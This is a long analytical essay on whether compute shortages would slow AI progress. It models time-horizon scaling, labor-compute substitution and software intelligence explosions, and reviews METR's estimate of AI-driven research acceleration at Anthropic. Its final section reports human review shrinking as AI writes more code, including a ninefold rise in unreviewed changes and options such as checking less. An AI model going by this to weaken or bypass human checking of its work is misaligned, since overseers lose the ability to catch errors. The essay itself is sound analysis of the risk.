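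This gave 30 data points spanning a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. Fitting a line to each group of points, with the same slope for all groups, gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The largest models fell somewhat short of their lines. One possible reason is that Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing the actual compute with the least that could have achieved the same training result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

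The fit is good, but two families are a small sample, and some of the leveling off at the top remained. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. Most of the recent progress has come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, and neither family consists of such models. The data also leave the pace of algorithmic progress very uncertain, with a best estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

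If the leveling off is real, a slowdown in compute growth delays AI progress more. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which γ falls as compute rises. Under that curve, a slowdown means AI reaches one-week tasks seven years later instead of two, because each further doubling of the time horizon needs a larger increase in compute than the last.

### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plans

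To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information, a technology news site, had reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as in the last year of the projections. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

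| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Slower growth delays distant milestones most, because more of the progress they need happens after the slowdown begins. It therefore delays high reliability more than moderate reliability on tasks of the same length. METR fits a curve to each AI's success rate, which drops as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses that curve to calculate the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/*s*), where *s* measures how steeply success drops. If *s* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. An AI then completes one-month tasks 80% of the time only when its 50% horizon reaches four months, two doublings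 after it could complete one-month tasks half the time. Those two doublings take 14 months on the old trend, but the forecast implies that each takes roughly a year and a half after the slowdown.

This matters for safety because some dangerous uses need reliability and others don't. An attacker who can try a thousand times may need only a low success rate. A company that wants AI to run its research unsupervised needs a high one, so slower growth in compute would delay the company more than the attacker.

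### Which assumptions matter most

The equations leave out both human and AI labor. Whitfill and colleagues tested the effect of adding human researchers, using an estimate that gives labor about two thirds of the weight in producing ideas. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

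So hiring more people hardly changes the result, but AI labor might, because it could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. The equations do not allow recursive self-improvement to keep accelerating progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such self-improvement begins.

The assumption that labs split compute between training and experiments in fixed shares gets less attention. By the numbers above, a one percent rise in training compute helps about as much as a one percent rise in experiment compute, even though training gets perhaps a tenth of the total. So a lab could double its training share from 10% to 20% and cut experiments by only a ninth. With the paper's values, that would lengthen its models' time horizon by about 30%, equal to almost three months of progress at the old pace. The lab couldn't repeat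 this many times, but the shift could offset the first months of a slowdown.

The spending plan is also out of date. Given OpenAI's later commitments, the slowdown may come after 2028, or sooner if weak sales force the company to cut back.

Finally, multiplying the length of tasks AI can do by a given factor may not always be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This undermines the assumption that γ was constant during the years when AI was crossing that range. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly, so the assumption is safer for today's longer tasks.

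### The measurements of 2026

The predicted slowdown doesn't start until about 2028, so nobody can test it yet. But compute kept growing at roughly its old pace through 2026, so according to the forecast's equations, the time horizon should have kept doubling every seven months.

AI models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, has grown about twice as fast since 2024 as it has on average since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the old trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. The best models had reached about a working week, roughly twice that, by November.

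Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported METR's extrapolation that AI would be able to complete tasks that take people a month sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, AI would reach that point around the middle of 2027, too early for a slowdown beginning in 2028 to delay it.

#### Why progress sped up

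Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, including the time horizon. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which gives AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

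*METR Time Horizons* suggests how the pace of progress could double without faster growth in total compute. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Once it takes a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The essay therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures show no sign of this yet.

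Evidence on individual developers is less clear. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a guess of around 10^27 FLOP for training Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about on the industry's long-run trend but may be above Anthropic's own. If so, part of the model's large gain came from a temporary burst of compute. But according to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

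Strict proportionality therefore failed over the past two years, because growth in the time horizon sped up without a similar speedup in compute growth. It could still hold over a decade if breakthroughs such as reasoning models arrive occasionally and each speeds up progress for a while. But the equations are a poor guide to the next two years, which is the period someone planning safety work for 2027 needs to know about.

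#### The limits of the measure

The measurements became unreliable just as progress seemed fastest. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. When an AI succeeds at nearly every task, its score depends on a few long ones, so one more success or failure changes it a lot. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

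Some of the speed-up in the 50% horizon may be noise of this kind. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still on the straight line through earlier reasoning models, even though its 50% horizon jumped. Fithian's result explains another part of the speed-up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so much of that increase was in the easy range. But Fithian's result can't explain the increase from an hour to a week.

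*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. The update let METR measure longer time horizons, but the new tasks also exposed weaknesses. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A single time horizon is a poor description of an AI that can write a week's worth of code but can't choose a worthwhile experiment.

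Time horizons on real work are also much shorter than METR's tasks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam analyzed records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tasks give figures more than 30 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

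Progress looks faster when measured at a lower success rate. By OpenAI's estimates, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. AI may be getting better at hard research tasks quickly, even if it is slow to become reliable at them.

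### How long the delay would be

How much slower compute growth delays AI depends on how much AI still has to improve and on whether compute caused the recent speed-up. The table assumes that the growth rate of compute halved at the end of November 2026, and shows how much later AI would be able to do tasks that take a person one month. The middle column assumes that AI starts with the ability to do 40-hour tasks at 50% reliability, as measured on METR's tasks. The last column starts from Naam's figure of 16-minute tasks at 80% reliability on real work.

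| Assumption about progress | Delay on METR's tasks | Delay on real work |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 7 months, in proportion to compute | 14 months | 5.4 years |
| It doubles every 3.6 months, in proportion to compute | 7 months | 2.8 years |
| It doubles every 3.6 months, but the extra speed doesn't depend on compute | 3 months | 1 year |

The third row seems to fit the evidence of the past two years best, because progress sped up without faster growth in compute. If the extra speed fades as reinforcement learning runs out of room to grow, the first row becomes more realistic.

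A sudden halving in 2026 would come much earlier than chip and power forecasts suggest. If it came at the start of 2028 instead, the delay on METR's tasks would almost disappear in every row, because AI would already have reached the milestone or be about to. On real work, the delay would still be seven months to a little over four years.

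## Can AI-run research make up for scarce computing power?

The proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves out research done by AI systems. A lab can run as many copies of these systems as its chips can support. If the copies do enough of the research, the result could be a *software intelligence explosion*, a form of recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up without any new chips.

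Skeptics reply that machine learning researchers mostly learn what works by training models and looking at the results. A thousand times more researchers sharing the same chips would have far more ideas than they could test. Shortages of chips and electricity would therefore still limit the speed of progress, even after AI had taken over the research.

### How much extra labor is worth

The disagreement is largely about one number, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. Economists often combine two inputs in a formula that keeps this elasticity, σ, constant. With equal weights, research output *R* depends on labor *L* and experiment compute *E*:

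*R* = (½*L*^*r* + ½*E*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

In this example, labor and compute both equal 1 today, and labor then rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, *r* is ½ and *R* is (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and *R* is 1/(½ × 0.01 + ½), or just under 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(*L* × *E*), which gives 10.

| Elasticity | Output with 10x labor | With 100x labor | With 1,000x labor | Ceiling |
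|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | 266x | none |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 8.3x | 16x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |

An elasticity below one limits how fast research can go, but that limit can be far off. At 0.8, a hundredfold increase in labor makes research five times as fast, which is only a third of its maximum speed, though a lab would already notice that extra researchers were helping less.

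The ceiling also depends on the weight of compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling equals one divided by that weight, so it is 2 if compute counts for half and 4 if it counts for a quarter. A lab that spends its budget well divides it roughly in proportion to the weights. METR (2026) describes experiment compute as a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research, so compute's weight is unlikely to be tiny.

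The values that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI can convert these multiples into time. If research output jumps to *m* times its old path and stays there, methods end up about *m*^0.95 times as efficient as they would have been. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, is very uncertain. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in labor would put methods about 6 months ahead at an elasticity of 0.5, 21 months at 1 and 31 months at 2. AI labor would probably keep growing instead of jumping once, but at an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor would put methods only about half a year ahead.

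### Why the same data support both answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula. The baseline version gave an elasticity above one, which would make compute and labor substitutes. The "frontier experiments" version, which accounts for the growing size of the best models, gave an elasticity below one, which would make them complements.

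The results differ because the two versions measure compute differently. The baseline uses the raw amount of computation. The other version uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of the best models, and those experiments now require much more compute than they used to.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the answer. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen by the square of the price change, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest models take 1,000 times as much compute as before. At a tenth of the price per unit of compute, an experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much relative to pay. Each researcher has 100 times the compute, so can run only a tenth as many of these experiments. A 100-fold rise in price has cut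 use by a factor of 10, so the elasticity is 0.5, even though the labs and their spending are the same as in the first calculation.

The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn anything useful about the next model. Labs can run far more small experiments than they could ten years ago, so if those are enough, abundant AI labor can be put to use. But labs have been managing with fewer near-frontier experiments per researcher, and if only those are informative, additional AI researchers would soon have no way to test their ideas.

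According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some innovations help large models much more than small ones. If a method saves 5% of the compute on a small model and 80% on a large one, researchers can't see most of its value without a large training run. If much of past progress came from methods like this, software can't improve quickly unless training runs grow too. Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky. It also finds that some earlier studies of a software explosion assumed software progress that was too slow, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

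Four companies also provide very little data, especially since Anthropic was founded in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023. Staff and compute grew together over the whole period, and almost all the research labor was human. Neither version has been tested on the case people want to know about, in which labor rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed.

### Getting more out of the same chips

In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the researcher Tom Davidson guessed that better software had driven about half of AI progress in the previous five years. He thought software might improve perhaps ten times as fast once AI could do all of a lab's research. He added that bottlenecks, such as diminishing returns, might prevent this.

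With a fixed supply of chips, speeding up research tenfold takes 100 times the labor at an elasticity of 1, and about 4,100 times at 0.8. At 0.5, no amount of labor is enough. Davidson's figure therefore holds only if compute becomes the limit after research has sped up a great deal. There are decent arguments that it would.

AI systems doing research could waste less computing power. They could plan each experiment more carefully, write faster code and stop a failing run after an hour instead of a week. Learning twice as much from each hour of chip time would have the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. One objection is that this gain is limited, because a lab that wastes half its experiments can only double its useful ones, even if it chooses perfectly, and after that it needs more chips.

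Better methods also let a lab do more with the chips it has, so it can run more experiments at last year's level. However, the lab will probably use the same methods to train a stronger model on all its chips, and then an experiment near the new frontier takes as much computing power as ever. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on this same point, and someone who strongly believes in small experiments will not be persuaded by this reply.

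A more general argument is that very low ceilings are hard to believe, because people keep finding ways to get the same result with a small fraction of the compute. An elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, for example, would mean that an unlimited number of researchers, however brilliant, could never more than double the pace on today's chips.

The formula itself may be wrong, because it assumes the elasticity stays the same however unequal the two inputs become. Nobody has measured the elasticity when the inputs are very unequal, and it could just as easily fall as rise.

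Together, these arguments make a ceiling of two look too low. They are much weaker evidence that there is no ceiling, because careful planning and small experiments only delay a lab's need for more chips.

### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

So far, the formula has treated extra labor as an outside input, but in a software explosion the research itself produces that labor, so the size of the feedback matters too. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. The paper describes two loops. In one, existing methods affect how easily researchers find new ones. In the other, existing methods produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research.

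The total strength of the loops is the percentage by which research speeds up when methods improve by one percent. Once methods are twice as good, research must go twice as fast to double them again in the same time, so doublings get faster only if the strength is above one. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. At a strength of 1.3, the next two take 9.7 and 7.9 months. At 0.7, they take 14.8 and 18.2 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

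A shortage of compute weakens the loop that runs through AI labor. At first, with equal weights, one percent more labor gives half a percent more research. What happens later depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Extra research from 1% more labor, today | After labor has grown 10x | After 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.76% | 0.91% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.8 | 0.50% | 0.36% | 0.24% |
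| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

At 0.5, the loop has almost stopped working by the time labor has grown tenfold. At 0.8, it weakens slowly, and an acceleration could last for some time before ending.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers inference compute. AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a lab gives half its experiment chips to its AI researchers and its labor increases a hundredfold, an elasticity of 1 gives a speed-up of √(100 × ½), or about 7-fold, instead of the 10-fold it would get without diverting any chips. Shortages of training compute, data and human labor can also weaken the feedback.

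*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labor and treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Better technology lets AI do more research with each unit of compute and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. If those tasks take up a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast AI on everything else makes the project only five times as fast. Reducing their share to a tenth raises the limit to ten times. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so a lab that met the paper's conditions for an intelligence explosion could still run out of chips.

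### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on what AI labor does in practice comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it. METR had expected little speedup. Because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, it thought a marked speedup would require a remarkable increase in some other input.

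Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how efficient its methods had become, internal forecasts and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

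#### How much faster

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change in the trend fits better.

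The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It reflects how precisely METR knows each model's score, but not which models belong in the comparison or how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is spread. METR tried other choices:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1–2.9x |
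| Models from other developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would be no surprise |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, and the METR team did not all agree on the conclusion. METR says the score may have dropped to 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

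Another weakness is that METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% higher, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5. The index also favors tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of them. Progress on open-ended work could be slower. But METR thinks the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact, and some growth rates had risen further just before the review ended.

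#### How much of it is due to AI

Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth there.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The 80% figure is a very uncertain judgment, and Anthropic's own staff don't agree on a number. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR doubts this because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it has lasted. METR does think causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

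Most of the help comes from AI assisting people. AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff saw early signs that this was changing. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. In that case the bottleneck was labor rather than chips, as one would expect early in any acceleration, however easily labor can substitute for computing power.

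#### What METR could not show

METR saw no major obstacles to further progress in the next 12 months, including in the compute available for training and experiments. It is tentative about this conclusion because its view kept changing as it received more detailed information, and it warns that it may have missed important bottlenecks.

Outsiders can't check the finding. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

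Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. It adds that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much is hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. But in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

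His argument about the roadmap is reasonable, but an outsider would need a list of what speeds research up and what still holds it back to judge whether a shortage of chips will slow the leading labs.

The exact size of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said in the public version of its risk report that it had not reached a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, reads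 it as showing that Anthropic has now passed the twofold threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

### What a doubled pace implies about chips

Suppose, as Davidson guessed, that software used to supply half of all progress and compute the other half. If compute's contribution has not sped up, software's must have tripled for total progress to double. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula for research output allows software progress to double at most, which would make total progress 1.5 times as fast. METR's main estimate is higher than that, but 1.5 is the bottom of its confidence interval, and the estimate with other developers' models is even lower.

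To go further, one would have to know how much research labor has grown, counting the work that AI adds. This table shows the elasticity that would let software progress triple if experiment compute stayed on its old path:

| Growth in research labor | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|
| 3x | no elasticity is high enough |
| 6x | about 2 |
| 9x | 1 |
| 12x | about 0.84 |
| 100x | about 0.64 |

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. The October figure would imply that labor and compute are mild complements, while the earlier one would imply that they are strong substitutes. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its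 individual employees do.

Records of output don't help much more. Anthropic reported that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done, though others at METR disagree. If coding and other work each took half of a researcher's time and were useful only in fixed proportions, the amount of useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that coding can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is worth little. If the true gain per researcher is only two- or threefold, AI labor alone can't explain a doubling of total progress on these assumptions.

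Greater use of compute for experiments may be part of the explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but extra chips for experiments, or for running the AI researchers, would also speed up the search for better methods. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. METR therefore observed a lab where AI labor and chips were both growing fast, while skeptics are concerned with the much harder case in which chips are scarce.

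AI labor will probably have grown further by the time a real compute shortage arrives, which changes how much the shortage would matter. Today, with equal weights on labor and compute, a lab that lost 10% of its experiment compute would lose about 5% of its research output. After a tenfold rise in labor, it would lose 9% if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, but only 2% if it is 2. Limits on chips will therefore slow AI more as AI takes over research if labor and compute are complements. If they are substitutes, the limits will matter less just as progress becomes most dangerous.

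## Is human oversight a bottleneck, and what happens when it is removed?

People still provide judgement in AI research, by choosing problems and deciding what results mean, and they check that the work is correct and safe. Extra chips can't do either job. The need for human judgement slows research until AI systems can supply their own, but checking slows it only while developers keep doing it.

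### How a fixed human share limits speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 20 of those days are work that only people can do. If AI does the other 80 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, so it runs 3.6 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, the 20 human days keep the speed-up below 5-fold. When people keep a share *h* of the work and the rest runs *s* times faster,

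speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of computers with many processors.

| Share of work that stays human | Speed-up if the rest runs 10x faster | If the rest runs 100x faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 5% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |

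In the 28-day project, human work takes up 71% of the time, up from 20% before, so speeding up the AI further would save little time. OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and slow further progress.

AI development can still speed up a lot when human work limits its pace. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before, which could happen even if people still did 44% of the original work and AI did the rest ten times faster.

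The human share is also less fixed than the formula implies. Companies can hire more people, and AI can take over more tasks. Running several projects at once helps less than it seems, because each one still needs 20 days of somebody's time. AI can even add to the human work by producing more to check and making mistakes that are harder to spot.

### How much judgement AI still lacks

AI is improving quickly at research tasks that people define for it. According to OpenAI's November report, its agents completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone in October 2026, double the share in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The company warns that part of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda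 humana*, 2026). In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Agents do much less of the choosing. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. The researchers who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea. Two months later, they said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, Infobae reports.

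Epoch AI tested the judgement of six models by giving them 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In October, the two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, but none of six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

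*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to a laboratory's work. A team based at Princeton took the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly abandoned them because of poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for running models unspent.

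Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work, so they may have favored their own approach. But Epoch AI's InnovationEval suggests the same. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

Anthropic has evidence that AI models' judgement is improving too. For *When AI builds itself*, it found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because it uses only moments when the person chose badly and because an AI does the grading, but these flaws cast less doubt on the improvement over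 five months.

Anthropic also argues that AI may not need much judgement to speed up research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that choosing a direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that is right, the 5% row of the table applies, and research could run almost seven times faster while people still choose the problems.

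Human judgement is therefore a limit today, but probably a temporary one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One of its researchers told the company they had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

### What happens to checking when AI writes more

The most detailed evidence on checking comes from an ordinary software company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output of code changes with AI. By April 2026 the average developer proposed 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. (AI use explains only part of this. The study's cautious estimate is that it raised output about 1.5-fold.)

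The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold because the firm also had more developers. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed as follows:

| Share of code changes with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

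The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without a comment. These figures imply that the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, although He and colleagues warn that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The measures are even less useful for judging AI safety, where the worst mistakes may be rare and slow to appear.

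Human work also holds back software after the code is written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer at the same time of year one year earlier. The gains shrink with each step toward a finished product:

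| Measure of output | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Saved sets of code changes (commits) | 2.8x |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Software releases | 1.3x |

The study gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next step. This is separate from the elasticity between research labor and chips. If AI's output and human effort had equal weights, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise the next step's output by only 26%.

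The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases is somewhat exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the commits include work by autonomous agents, but the study has no release figure for these agents because they can't release software. Without them, commits rose 140%. A release can also contain more than it used to. And developers may publish little of the extra code because few people want it. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

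AI companies face the same pressure on a larger scale. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but all that code still needs review. If reading colleagues' code took 10% of an engineer's time before, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 80%. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

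In October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Over a five-day week, that is about eight agent workdays for each of the researcher's own, so spending an hour checking each one would fill the researcher's whole day. An hour may not be enough, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

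Automating the work can also make people worse at checking it. An engineer who no longer writes code gradually loses the detailed knowledge needed to notice that something is wrong. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on some days everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

### Four ways to lift the limit

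A company that can't review code fast enough can give reviewers better tools, use AI reviewers, have people read only a sample, or check less. All four get code merged faster, but they differ greatly in how many errors get through.

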